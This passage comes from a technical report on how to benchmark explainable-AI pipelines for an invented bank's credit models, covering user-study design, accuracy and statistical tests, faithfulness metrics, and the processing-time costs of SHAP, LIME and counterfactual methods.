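The right readers and task depend on what the explanation is for. Liao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, note that an engineer looking for faults may insist on faithfulness, while a layperson using a model's advice may accept a less faithful explanation if it is shorter. The bank's readers are loan officers, who need to anticipate the model's decisions and notice its mistakes, and a test on data scientists could favour a different pipeline. In a survey by Stefanowski, 148 people chose the best explanations of animal photos, and those with experience of XAI preferred a different method from those without.

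Details of the task can change the conclusion. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and Belém, 2021) tested three explainers with fraud analysts, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later tested the same explainers with the same analysts. In the first study, half of the transactions were fraudulent, and the main measure was the share of correct decisions. Explanations appeared to restore much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw the model's score. The later study used the real fraud rate of 15%, weighted errors by their cost and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and the benefit disappeared. Because several things changed at once, nobody can say which was responsible, but the later set-up was closer to the analysts' real work.

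People who know a subject can often guess a model's output without reading the explanation. Kim and colleagues therefore used bird species and hid their names, while Bin Rawshan and colleagues relabelled poisonous and edible mushrooms as "Type 1" and "Type 2". Unfamiliar material gives a better measure of what people learn from the explanation. But people also need some knowledge of a subject to recognise an absurd prediction, so a test on unfamiliar material is a poor measure of whether they would catch errors.

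The bank should keep using loan cases even though loan officers are familiar with them, because the officers' knowledge is part of the situation it wants to test. It can limit guessing by including equal numbers of cases in which the model is right and wrong, as Hase and Bansal did. An officer who simply judges whether the applicant will repay then predicts the model's decisions no better than chance.

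### Features, settings and displays

With 20 features, the five pipelines show very different amounts of information. A tree with three levels of questions can use at most seven features, while the EBM has 20 curves and the SHAP chart has 20 bars. Amarasinghe and colleagues cut their charts to six features, and the bank could do the same. The six bars and the average risk would no longer add up to the prediction, so the chart would need a seventh bar for the other 14 features combined.

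Forcing all pipelines to show the same number of features in their explanations would remove a real advantage of the tree, so it makes more sense to limit the number only when comparing explainers of one model. Every participant should still see all 20 of the applicant's values, just as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues listed all eight facts about each flat even when the model used only two.

The bank also needs a written rule for which methods to include, for example that a method must handle tabular classification and have a maintained public implementation. A benchmark can't identify the best method if it doesn't test that method. Expected Gradients was the best explainer overall in the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, but none of the related studies they reviewed had tested it.

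The models should get equal tuning effort, such as the same number of hours to search for good settings. Otherwise, a carefully tuned EBM might beat boosted trees run with default settings. The scoring rule for accuracy, the hardware and the test questions should also be the same for every model.

Explainers are harder to tune fairly. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) warns that settings can change an explanation drastically, and that automatic tuning isn't possible because no single metric measures how good an explanation is overall. Klein and colleagues chose settings by looking at examples, as did *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). This keeps researchers from tuning an explainer to the metric they will later use to evaluate it, but it relies on their subjective judgment.

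Some methods also have more adjustable settings than others. In *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024), SHAP had none and scored worse than the other methods on some problems, possibly for that reason.

Belaid and colleagues ran every explainer with its default settings, but tuned settings show what a method can achieve. The bank could report both, as long as it tunes on applications outside the test. If the methods rank the same under default and tuned settings, the choice of settings matters little. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) ran this kind of check and found that quadrupling the size of SHAP's background sample, the reference data for its calculations, made no significant difference to its results.

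Displays need equal care as well. Stefanowski reports that the original graphics of three image explainers differed so much that they confused people in a pilot test, so the researcher redrew them in one format. A shared format is right when explainers produce the same kind of output. A tree and a counterfactual can't share one, so each needs its own good display, with the same feature names, the same amount of design work and a tutorial of similar length.

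The evidence on how much explanation format matters is mixed. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and written explanations with no explanation, and its title gives the conclusion. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), however, cites an earlier experiment by the same researchers in which people understood LIME and SHAP charts better with a written summary. The summary was added to the chart, so the improvement may have come from the extra information and not from the change of format.

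### Fixing the hypotheses and analysis in advance

Five pipelines allow ten pairwise comparisons. If there were no real differences and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent comparisons would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. These comparisons share pipelines, so the true figure is somewhat lower but still far above 5%. The bank should therefore decide before collecting data which comparisons matter, how many people it needs, whom it will exclude and how large a difference would affect its choice.

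*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last of these is useful. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify artificial curves, with highlighting meant to mark the relevant part of each curve. The highlighting looked the same in every group, but its position was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The team registered its hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, and treated a loss of ten percentage points as the threshold for a meaningful difference.

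Accuracy was 6.6 points lower with 85% correct highlighting than with fully correct highlighting. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so the team called the result inconclusive. Without the threshold, the team could easily have reported no difference.

The study also suggests that 50 people per group may be too few. Baer and colleagues had calculated that groups of this size would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. But scores in the group with fully correct highlighting varied more than they had assumed, with some people doing very well and others doing little better than guessing.

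## Measuring predictive performance

Once the bank has finalized its pipelines, it can measure their predictive performance without participants. The five pipelines need only three measurements because C, D and E share a model. The bank also needs to check separately how faithful the explainers in C and D are to that model.

### Held-out data and tuning

A model can do well on the cases it learned from just by memorising them, so the researcher has to keep some cases back for testing. With little data, the score depends heavily on which cases end up in the test set. Cross-validation reduces this dependence. The researcher divides the data into, say, five equal folds, trains the model on four of them and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every fold has been the test set once. The final score is the average of the five.

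The bank should tune each model using only the training folds. If it tried 50 settings for the EBM and reported the best of the 50 test scores, part of that score would be luck, and the EBM would probably do worse on new applicants. Instead, for each test fold, the bank should split the other four folds again, choose the settings on these inner splits, retrain the model on all four folds and only then use the test fold. Anything else the bank calculates from the data, such as the average that fills a gap in an applicant's record, should also come only from the training data. The bank should use the same folds for all the models.

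This nesting multiplies the number of training runs. Billa and colleagues, who used four folds and a systematic search for settings, needed more than 700,000 runs for about 14,000 evaluations.

### A metric that suits the task

Accuracy is the share of cases the model classifies correctly. It can be misleading when one outcome is much more common than the other, as in the earlier example of approving everybody. The benchmark uses newly trained models, whose accuracy differs slightly from that of the bank's first tree and ensemble. The table shows invented results for 1,000 test applications, of which 200 end in default.

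| Model (invented) | Defaulters caught | Defaulters missed | Good applicants refused | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everybody | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A: shallow tree | 90 | 110 | 80 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| B: EBM | 120 | 80 | 60 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| C, D and E: boosted trees | 130 | 70 | 60 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

F1 combines precision, the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, with recall, the share of defaulters that the model catches:

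F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of defaulters caught, FP the number of good applicants refused and FN the number of defaulters missed. For the tree, this gives 180 / (180 + 80 + 110) = 0.49. The tree is barely more accurate than approving everybody, but its F1 score reflects the 90 defaulters it catches.

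F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, but in lending they are rarely equally bad. If a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good customer, approving everybody costs 1,000 units, using the tree costs 630, the EBM 460 and the boosted trees 410. A bank that knows its costs should report this total cost alongside accuracy.

For a model that predicts a number, such as the amount lost on a default, the usual metric is R²:

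R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the prediction for it and ȳ the average of the true values. Suppose three defaults cost 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 euros and the model predicts 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. The squared errors add up to 1 million and the squared distances from the average add up to 2 million, so R² is 0.5. One large error can dominate the result because the errors are squared. On held-out data, R² can fall below zero, which means predicting the average would have worked better.

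The gap between B and C is only ten applications in 1,000. Both models classify the same applications, so the difference comes only from those that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 90 of these, with the boosted trees right on 50 and the EBM right on 40. Ninety tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in three, so the bank can't conclude from this result that the boosted trees are more accurate.

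### Testing on shifted data

Random folds come from the same pool of cases, so they can't show how well a model predicts when the applicants change. Testing on them would not have revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on words that happened to correlate with the label.

The inputs can shift, for example if the bank starts lending to younger people, and so can the share of each outcome, for example if a recession doubles the default rate. Billa and colleagues tested their models under such shifts as well as on ordinary folds. The bank's simplest test of this kind is to train on older loans and test on the most recent year. It should report this score separately from the score on ordinary folds. If the EBM fell from 0.86 to 0.84 and the boosted trees from 0.87 to 0.82, an average of the two tests would hide the change in ranking.

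### Rank tests across datasets

A researcher who wants to know which kind of model is better in general needs many datasets. Averaging accuracy over them works badly because some datasets are much harder than others. Researchers usually rank the models on each dataset instead, with 1 for the best, and compare their average ranks.

The Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With *N* datasets, *k* models and average ranks *R*, the statistic is:

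χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × (ΣR² − k(k + 1)² / 4)

Suppose a researcher tests the bank's three kinds of model on ten credit datasets and gets average ranks of 2.6 for the tree, 1.9 for the EBM and 1.5 for the boosted trees. These invented ranks give χ² = 10 × (12.62 − 12) = 6.2. This exceeds 5.99, the threshold for three models at the 5% level, so at least two of them probably differ.

The Nemenyi test then finds which ones. It calculates a critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

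CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

For three models at the 5% level, *q* is 2.343, which makes the critical difference 1.05. The tree and the boosted trees are 1.1 apart, so they differ significantly. The EBM is within 1.05 of both, so it does not differ significantly from either.

A critical-difference diagram displays this result. Each model appears at its average rank on a horizontal line, and a thick bar joins models that are not significantly different. In this example, one bar would join the tree to the EBM and another the EBM to the boosted trees. If the tree and the boosted trees differ from each other, the EBM must differ from at least one of them, but ten datasets are too few to show which.

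Ranks also don't show the size of each difference. A model that wins by 0.001 on every dataset gets a perfect average rank, so a diagram of ranks should have the actual scores beside it. The folds of one dataset can't be treated as separate datasets, because their training data overlap. The bank has only its own loans, so it should compare its models case by case, as above.

### Accuracy and agreement with the model

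Some explainers build a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. Three percentages then describe performance, and people often confuse them. Suppose the bank trains a small decision tree to imitate its boosted trees and tests both on the same 1,000 applications.

| Invented results | Surrogate agrees with the boosted trees | Surrogate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees right | 800 (both right) | 70 (surrogate wrong) |
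| Boosted trees wrong | 100 (both wrong) | 30 (surrogate right) |

- The accuracy of the boosted trees is (800 + 70) / 1,000 = 87%.
- The accuracy of the surrogate on the true outcomes is (800 + 30) / 1,000 = 83%.
- The surrogate's agreement with the boosted trees is (800 + 100) / 1,000 = 90%.

If the boosted trees make the decisions and the surrogate only explains them, the bank needs the 87% to judge the decisions and the 90% to judge the explanation. The 83% matters only if the surrogate makes the decisions.

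The boosted trees refuse 190 of the 1,000 applicants, so a surrogate that approved everybody would agree with them 81% of the time. Even 90% agreement is only nine percentage points better. Agreement also measures only whether outputs match, so two surrogates can match the model equally often while relying on different features. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) see this weakness in most evaluations of explainers.

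### Deletion and insertion tests

SHAP and similar explainers return feature scores rather than predictions, so researchers cannot compare their output with the model's predictions. Researchers usually test the scores by changing the input and checking whether the model responds as the scores imply.

Like the faithfulness measure of Bodria and colleagues, a deletion test removes the highest-ranked features first. It records the model's output after each step. For the refused applicant in the earlier example, SHAP gave debts +22 points, missed payments +15, time in job +8 and income −3. "Removing" debts means replacing them with a typical value. If the ensemble simply added up these contributions, the estimated risk would go from 62% to 40%, 25%, 17% and finally 20%, an average of 33%. Removing the features in the opposite order would give an average of 49%. A lower average is better because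 it means the most important features were removed first.

An insertion test starts with a typical applicant's values and puts the real ones back one at a time, again in order from the highest-ranked feature. The risk goes from 20% to 42%, 57%, 65% and 62%. A higher average risk is better.

The two tests favour the same ranking here because the contributions add up. If the model instead raised the risk only for applicants with both high debts and missed payments, removing either feature would remove the whole increase. An explainer that found only one of them would therefore do well on deletion. On insertion, the risk would not rise until the other feature was restored too.

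Both tests can also mislead for the same reasons:

- Replacing a value may create an impossible applicant, such as a 19-year-old with eight years in the same job. The model never learned from such cases, so its output may reflect their strangeness and not the importance of the feature.
- Two features may carry the same information. If the data include both total debts and monthly repayments, removing one may change little even though the model relies on it.
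- The choice of replacement value favours explainers that use the same value in their own calculations.

These problems help explain why metrics often disagree. Klein and colleagues used 20 metrics, most of them for faithfulness, to score 17 explainers of image models, and checked whether metrics for the same criterion ranked each explainer similarly. For four of the explainers, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27% of cases. They agreed much more often on three others, including two versions of SHAP.

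An explainer's rank can depend heavily on the metric. Occlusion, which hides parts of an image and measures how the output changes, came second on one faithfulness metric for images and sixteenth on another. On three-dimensional medical scans, the explainer Input × Gradient came third on deletion and fifteenth on insertion, so a researcher who reported only one of these tests could have presented it as one of the best explainers or one of the worst.

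Klein and colleagues recommend ranking the explainers on many metrics, then reporting each explainer's average rank and how much its ranks vary. This protects against choosing a convenient metric. It doesn't show whether the top-ranked explainer is good, since one will rank first even if all of them are poor.

### Tests with a planted answer

Researchers can test whether an explainer is right, and not just better than others, by building data in which they know the important features. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy images and trained three kinds of model to classify them. They varied the background and how the shapes determined the class, which gave 12 datasets of 40,000 images each. A good explanation should highlight the blocks, so one of their scores is the share of total importance that an explainer assigns to them.

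One study compared 16 explainers with four baselines that ignore the model: random numbers, the image itself and two edge-detection filters. The baselines matched or beat various explainers in some settings. When the blocks could appear anywhere in the image and neighbouring background pixels were correlated, one edge filter outperformed nearly all the explainers, even though it would produce the same picture for any model, including an untrained one. However, the blocks stood out strongly in that setting, which made edges unusually informative. The researchers advise caution about those results.

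*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype website built on such datasets. Researchers upload an explainer's code, the site runs it on hidden test images, and a leaderboard displays the scores. The team reports that popular explainers often struggle to beat random baselines, based on its earlier experiments on images. The paper adds no new experiments, and the team had only planned tests on tabular data. The finding is a good reason to include a random baseline in every benchmark, but weak evidence about how SHAP performs on loan data.

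A weakness of planted answers is that the model may not use the features the researcher planted. It might recognise a block from one corner. It might also use suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the answer but help the model correct other features. Suppose one branch of the bank always records debts 10% too high, although its customers default no more often than others. A good model would use the branch to correct the debts. An explainer that gives importance to the branch would then describe the model correctly, but a planted-answer test would count this as an error.

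Clark and colleagues defend that verdict because a reader may conclude that the branch's customers are riskier. They object that faithfulness metrics reward explanations that highlight suppressors. But a loan officer who wants to know whether the model uses the branch needs an explanation that shows this. Planted answers therefore test whether an explanation identifies features related to the outcome, which is not quite the same as testing whether it is faithful to the model.

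Miró-Nicolau and colleagues determine the correct explanation from the model's behaviour. They build on an earlier dataset of artificial birds with removable parts such as wings and beaks. Its training images include birds with missing parts, so the model has already learned from incomplete birds when the researcher removes a wing. The wing's true importance is the resulting change in the model's output. The team extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables.

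For tables, the model was a neural network with three input features, each divided into 100 steps. The true importance of a feature was the change in output when its value dropped by one step. On a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match, the explainers scored as follows:

| Explainer | Similarity to the true importance |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.98 |
| LORE | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.64 |
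| DeepLIFT | 0.64 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.56 |

Gradient's lead is less meaningful than it looks because the method measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature, which is almost exactly how the researchers defined importance. SHAP and LIME replaced features with zero in this experiment, so they measured something different. If the researchers had defined true importance as the effect of removing a feature completely, the ranking might well have changed.

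An explainer's score also depends on how its explanations are compared with the truth. On silhouettes, LIME had the lowest similarity score (0.29) of six explainers but the highest score (0.93) on a measure of how well it separates important areas from random ones. Gradient scored 0.38 for similarity but only 0.50 on the other measure, no better than chance. Researchers therefore still have to decide what "important" means, even though the 2026 work removes the problem of impossible inputs and ties the truth to the model.

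For pipeline C, the bank should report deletion and insertion, state which replacement values it used, and include random feature scores for comparison. Pipeline D is easier to check. If a counterfactual indicates approval with debts at 33% of income, the bank can enter that change and see whether the boosted trees approve the loan.

### Whether interpretable models cost accuracy

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 tabular datasets to test the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They searched extensively over model settings and used cross-validation, for a total of 68,500 model runs. They found no strict trade-off on tabular data.

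*GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by the same group, used default or recommended settings on 12 datasets. The newer study's tuning makes its result more convincing.

"No strict trade-off" doesn't mean that every interpretable model matches every black box. Kruschel and colleagues focused on additive models and judged interpretability from their own examination of the models' plots. Their experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how additive models compare with newer black boxes.

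A 2022 benchmark in the *Journal of Big Data* was less favourable to interpretable models, largely because its definition of them was stricter. It measured the "cost of comprehensibility", the gap between the best black box and the best interpretable model as a percentage of the better score. The interpretable models were decision trees, logistic regression and rule lists, each limited to seven elements, such as seven rules. The black boxes were neural networks, random forests and support vector machines, along with versions of the three simple models with more than 50 elements. The researchers trained all the models on 75% of each of 90 classification datasets, tuned them by five-fold cross-validation within that part, and tested them on the rest.

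The best black box had a higher F1 score than the interpretable model on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%). Its advantage was small on most datasets and very large on a few, while on some the interpretable model scored far higher. The average difference would therefore not reliably predict the difference on any particular dataset. The black box's advantage tended to be larger when a straight boundary could not separate the classes, and smaller when the data contained a lot of noise.

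The 69% figure probably overstates the advantage of black boxes over the interpretable models tested. The researchers chose the best model of each type by its test score. A high test score can be partly luck, and this favoured the black boxes because there were up to six of them to choose from and only three interpretable models. The researchers also left out a strong candidate of each type, boosted trees among the black boxes and additive models among the interpretable ones.

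The study also trained small surrogates on the predictions of the best black box. On datasets where the black box was ahead, these surrogates predicted the true outcomes better on average than small models trained directly on the data. The researchers suggest that the black box filters out noise that the small model would otherwise learn from. In the invented bank, the surrogate likewise scored 83%, compared with 81% for the ordinary tree.

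The two benchmarks are compatible, because limiting a model to a handful of rules often reduces accuracy somewhat, while limiting it to a sum of curves often reduces it only slightly. In the invented bank example, accuracy falls by six points with the shallow tree and by one with the EBM. The choice of metric matters here too, since the tree's cost of comprehensibility is 7% when calculated from accuracy but 27% when calculated from F1.

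*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, trying additive models next and moving to black boxes only if they perform noticeably better. This suits the bank, which has to train all three kinds of model anyway.

Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, as *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes. An EBM can include interactions between some pairs of features, but would predict poorly if default were likely only for applicants with high debts, irregular income and a new job all at once.

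Images and text consist almost entirely of such combinations. A single pixel means little without its neighbours, and the word "good" has the opposite effect after "not". Neither benchmark tested images or text, so their results don't apply to them. Evidence from the experiments by Herm and colleagues is consistent with this limit, since the neural network's lead was far larger on brain scans than on tabular data about heart patients.

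## Measuring processing time

Processing time consists of set-up time, which a pipeline needs once, and per-explanation time, which it needs for each further explanation. For *n* explanations, the total is:

T(n) = set-up time + n × per-explanation time

### Totals and break-even points

The table applies this formula to the invented bank's 10,000 cases.

| Pipeline (invented) | Set-up time | Per-explanation time | Total for 10,000 explanations |
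|---|---|---|---|
| A: shallow tree | 0.1 s | 0 s | 0.1 s |
| B: EBM | 30 s | 0.001 s | 40 s |
| C: boosted trees with SHAP | 5 s | 0.07 s | 705 s (12 minutes) |
| D: boosted trees with counterfactual search | 5 s | 2 s | 20,005 s (5.6 hours) |

A needs no further computation because every officer sees the same tree. B only has to look up the applicant's values on its curves. E, which shows only the boosted trees' prediction, takes at most 5 seconds.

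The order of B and C depends on the number of explanations. B takes 25 seconds longer to set up but saves 0.069 seconds on each explanation, so the two totals are equal when:

30 + 0.001n = 5 + 0.07n, which gives n = 25 / 0.069 ≈ 362

C is faster for up to a few hundred applicants, and B is faster beyond that. A single total doesn't show this difference, so a benchmark should report both parts of the processing time.

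The result also depends on whether set-up time includes tuning. If the bank tries 50 settings with five-fold cross-validation, it trains each model 250 times. At 30 seconds per run for the EBM and 5 for the boosted trees, tuning adds 7,500 seconds to B and 1,250 to C. The break-even point moves from 362 to about 91,000 explanations, and C becomes faster for the bank's 10,000 cases. The bank should therefore report tuning time separately, since it may tune a model once and retrain it monthly with the same settings.

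Total processing time is most useful for work that can run overnight. D's 5.6 hours would fit into one night, and dividing the applicants among 20 processor cores could reduce that to about 17 minutes. But an officer who requests a single counterfactual would still wait two seconds. That is probably acceptable in a loan interview, but not in payment systems that have to respond within milliseconds. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems.

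Processing time excludes the time people spend reading. In an experiment by Amarasinghe and colleagues, fraud analysts took about a minute per decision. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take 167 hours, which would make C's 12 minutes negligible. Reading time also depends on how easy an explanation is to use, so it belongs with understandability.

### Why exact Shapley values are slow

SHAP's contributions are Shapley values, which come from game theory. For a model with *d* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

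φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset *S* of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known. Most models can't run with missing features, so the explainer fills the gaps with values from a background sample of other cases and averages the outputs.

Suppose a model uses only debts and missed payments. It gives a risk of 20% when neither is known, 30% with debts alone, 25% with missed payments alone and 57% with both. Debts add 10 points if they come first and 32 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the average, 21. Missed payments add 5 or 27 points, so their Shapley value is 16. The base value of 20 and the two Shapley values add up to 57.

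Two features have four subsets, and each additional feature doubles the number. The bank's 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. With a background sample of 100 cases, one exact explanation needs about 105 million model outputs. If each output took 10 microseconds, explaining one applicant's result would take over 17 minutes, and explaining all 10,000 would take about 121 days.

### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and FastSHAP

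KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, evaluates only a sample of the subsets. It then finds the contributions whose sums best match the model's average outputs for those subsets. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight in this fit. With 20 features, a subset of one feature has 48,620 times the weight of a subset of ten.

Explanations commonly use a few hundred subsets each. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used 400 subsets and 25 background cases, which comes to 10,000 model outputs per explanation.

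Sampling introduces random error, which affects small contributions most. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) used KernelSHAP to measure how 100 adjectives affected the answers of language models. It sampled 200 subsets for each of 285 questions, which required 57,000 calls to each model. This was enough to detect the adjectives with large effects, but the estimates for those in the middle of the range were noisier.

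TreeSHAP avoids sampling by using the structure of decision trees. As it works down each tree, it tracks what proportion of all feature subsets of each size would reach each leaf, so it can handle all the subsets together. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the number of steps grows in proportion to *TLD*² in the worst case, where *T* is the number of trees, *L* the number of leaves per tree and *D* the depth. Going through the subsets separately takes a number of steps proportional to *TLd*2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of features. For 300 trees with 32 leaves each, a depth of 5 and 20 features, the formulas give 240,000 and 201 billion. They leave out constant factors, so the comparison is approximate.

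TreeSHAP works only with tree models. When a tree splits on a missing feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by how many training cases took each. Its values are exact under this weighting but may differ from those that KernelSHAP calculates with a background sample.

The invented time of 0.07 seconds for pipeline C is based on an explainer that treats the boosted trees as a black box. If C used TreeSHAP instead, and it took 0.001 seconds, C's total would fall from 705 to 15 seconds, and B would never become faster than C.

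Algorithms that share the name "TreeSHAP" can differ greatly in speed. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) compares successive algorithms on the same SHAP calculation for trees, using one large dataset. The estimate for the 2020 algorithm was 8 years. A 2022 version for graphics processors (GPUs) reduced this to 3 months, and a 2023 algorithm to 44 minutes. The paper's own method took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a GPU. A timing for "SHAP" therefore means little unless the benchmark names the algorithm, the software version and the hardware.

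Processing time also depends on the shape of the trees. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) reports that a newer algorithm was faster than TreeSHAP on all 12 boosted ensembles tested, but the speed-up on an ordinary processor ranged from 1.06 to 10.59 times. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) reports that its new algorithm was faster than the standard SHAP package for trees up to 18 levels deep, but slower for trees with 21 or more.

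*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shifts most of the computation into set-up by training a neural network to predict the Shapley values for any input in a single step. The training repeatedly picks an input and a subset of features, checks how well the predicted contributions account for the output of the model being explained on that subset, and adjusts the network. It therefore doesn't need correct Shapley values to learn from.

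On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, training FastSHAP took 694 minutes, and explaining 1,000 images took another 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP took 454 minutes for the same 1,000 images, so FastSHAP becomes faster overall after about 1,530 images. On another image dataset, where training took 146 minutes and KernelSHAP was slower, the break-even point is about 134 images. The comparison method affects the break-even point more than the dataset does. GradCAM, an explainer that doesn't compute Shapley values, took 0.38 minutes for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so FastSHAP would have to explain about two million images to become faster overall.

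*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger et al., 2026) reports break-even points for another trained explainer of image models. Training took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs. Including training, the explainer became faster overall than the slowest rival, which needed 13.6 seconds per image, after 1,190 images, and faster than a rival that needed 0.86 seconds after 19,190. With shorter training or extra refinement of each explanation, the break-even points ranged from 530 to 51,760 images. These figures are based on elapsed time, and counting GPU hours instead would make them about four times higher if the rivals ran on a single GPU.

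A trained explainer can also be wrong, and running it longer does not make it more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained explainers for eight definitions of Shapley values and compared each with KernelSHAP run on many samples. The closest-matching explainer picked the same top feature about 90% of the time. In the other 10%, a loan officer would see the wrong reason at the top of the chart. The bank would also have to retrain the explainer whenever it replaced the model.

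### LIME, counterfactual search and optimal trees

LIME's processing time depends mainly on how many altered copies of the input it runs through the model, typically 5,000. Using 1,000 copies would take about a fifth of the time but give less stable weights. LIME treats every model as a black box, so it can't use tree structure as TreeSHAP does.

A counterfactual search tries changes to an applicant's values until the decision reverses, then looks for a smaller change that still works. It has no fixed number of steps, so the time can vary greatly from one applicant to the next. The search may need only a few attempts for an applicant just above the bank's risk limit, but for one far above it, the search may need thousands or fail.

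Optimal trees take longer to train than ordinary trees, but no longer to explain. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 758 million ways to choose the questions for a full tree of three levels. An ordinary tree-building program compares only 130 options because it never changes a question once it is chosen. Programs for optimal trees can rule out most possibilities without checking them one by one, but they are still much slower. With the hundredfold slowdown that Billa and colleagues measured, A's set-up time would rise from 0.1 to 10 seconds, which is still less than B's.

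### Error against time

KernelSHAP's processing time depends on how many subsets the user chooses to sample. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many samples. Suppose SHAP takes 0.07 seconds in pipeline C and its scores are typically off by 2 percentage points. With a quarter of the samples, it would take about 0.018 seconds and its scores would typically be off by 4 points. For the refused applicant in the earlier example, debts scored +22 and missed payments +15. If the score for debts were 4 points too low and the score for missed payments 4 points too high, their order would reverse.

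The benchmark should therefore run each approximate explainer with several sample sizes and plot error against time. Measuring the error requires correct values for comparison. At 17 minutes per applicant, the bank could calculate exact Shapley values for 50 applicants in about 15 hours. When exact calculation is impossible, researchers can follow Jethani and colleagues, who ran KernelSHAP until its values settled.

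Comparing methods at a single point on the curve can mislead because their curves may cross. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), an estimator based on a linear model generally stopped improving as the sample grew. A tree-based estimator was about as accurate as older methods on small samples and often the most accurate on large ones.

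The horizontal axis should show time rather than the number of samples, since the work per sample can differ between methods. *Shapley Values* (2025) compares KernelSHAP with PermutationSHAP, which adds features one at a time in random order. In the versions tested, one sample required two evaluations for KernelSHAP but 20 for PermutationSHAP with ten features. PermutationSHAP was more precise for the same number of samples, but the paper recommends KernelSHAP when evaluations take most of the time. Jethani and colleagues, who counted evaluations, found that permutation methods tended to need fewer on three tabular datasets, so the better choice seems to depend on the data.

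Counting evaluations can also mislead, because some estimators do a lot of other computation. ShapleyOG uses the results so far to choose which subset to evaluate next, which saves evaluations but takes time. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) plotted the method's average error against total time for different evaluation times. When an evaluation took 0.01 seconds, another estimator, OddSHAP, reached the same accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lowest error for a given total time.

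For the larger problems, ShapleyOG spent about 15 minutes on its own calculations when it made 8,192 model evaluations. The evaluations would take 82 seconds at 0.01 seconds each, nearly 14 minutes at 0.1 seconds and 23 hours at 10 seconds, so the extra calculations matter less when the model is slower. These results come from ShapleyOG's developers, who also report that other estimators did better on a few small problems.

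### Running the measurements

All pipelines should run on the same processor with the same number of cores. If a pipeline uses a GPU, the bank should report its time with and without the GPU. Nothing else should be running on the machine.

The first run is often slow because the computer has to load or compile the software, so SHAP's *Benchmark XGBoost explanations*, a notebook in the package's documentation, runs every explainer once before the timed run. If the bank's system restarts for each request, however, officers will wait through the slow first run every time, and the bank should report that time too.

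Each measurement needs repeating, both for the same applicant and for different ones. In one experiment, *QuadraSHAP* (2026) explained 20 inputs for each of five separately trained models, which covers variation between models and inputs.

The bank should report the median, the mean and a measure of the slowest cases, such as the time within which 95% of explanations finish. Suppose D takes 1 second for 90% of applicants and 11 seconds for the rest. The median is 1 second, which describes the usual wait. The mean is 2 seconds and belongs in T(n), because multiplying the median by 10,000 would underestimate the total by half. The 95% figure is 11 seconds, which shows that some officers will face a long wait.

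A slow method may need a time limit, which should be the same for every pipeline and fixed in advance. Rundel and colleagues stopped one older calculation after 24 hours, before it had finished once on a problem with 1,024 features. Leaving such runs out of the average would favour slow methods. For example, if 95 counterfactual searches take 2 seconds each and five hit a limit of 60 seconds, the average without those five is 2 seconds. Counting them as 60 seconds each gives 4.9 seconds, and the true average is at least that high. The bank should report 4.9 seconds as a minimum and state that 5% of applicants received no explanation.

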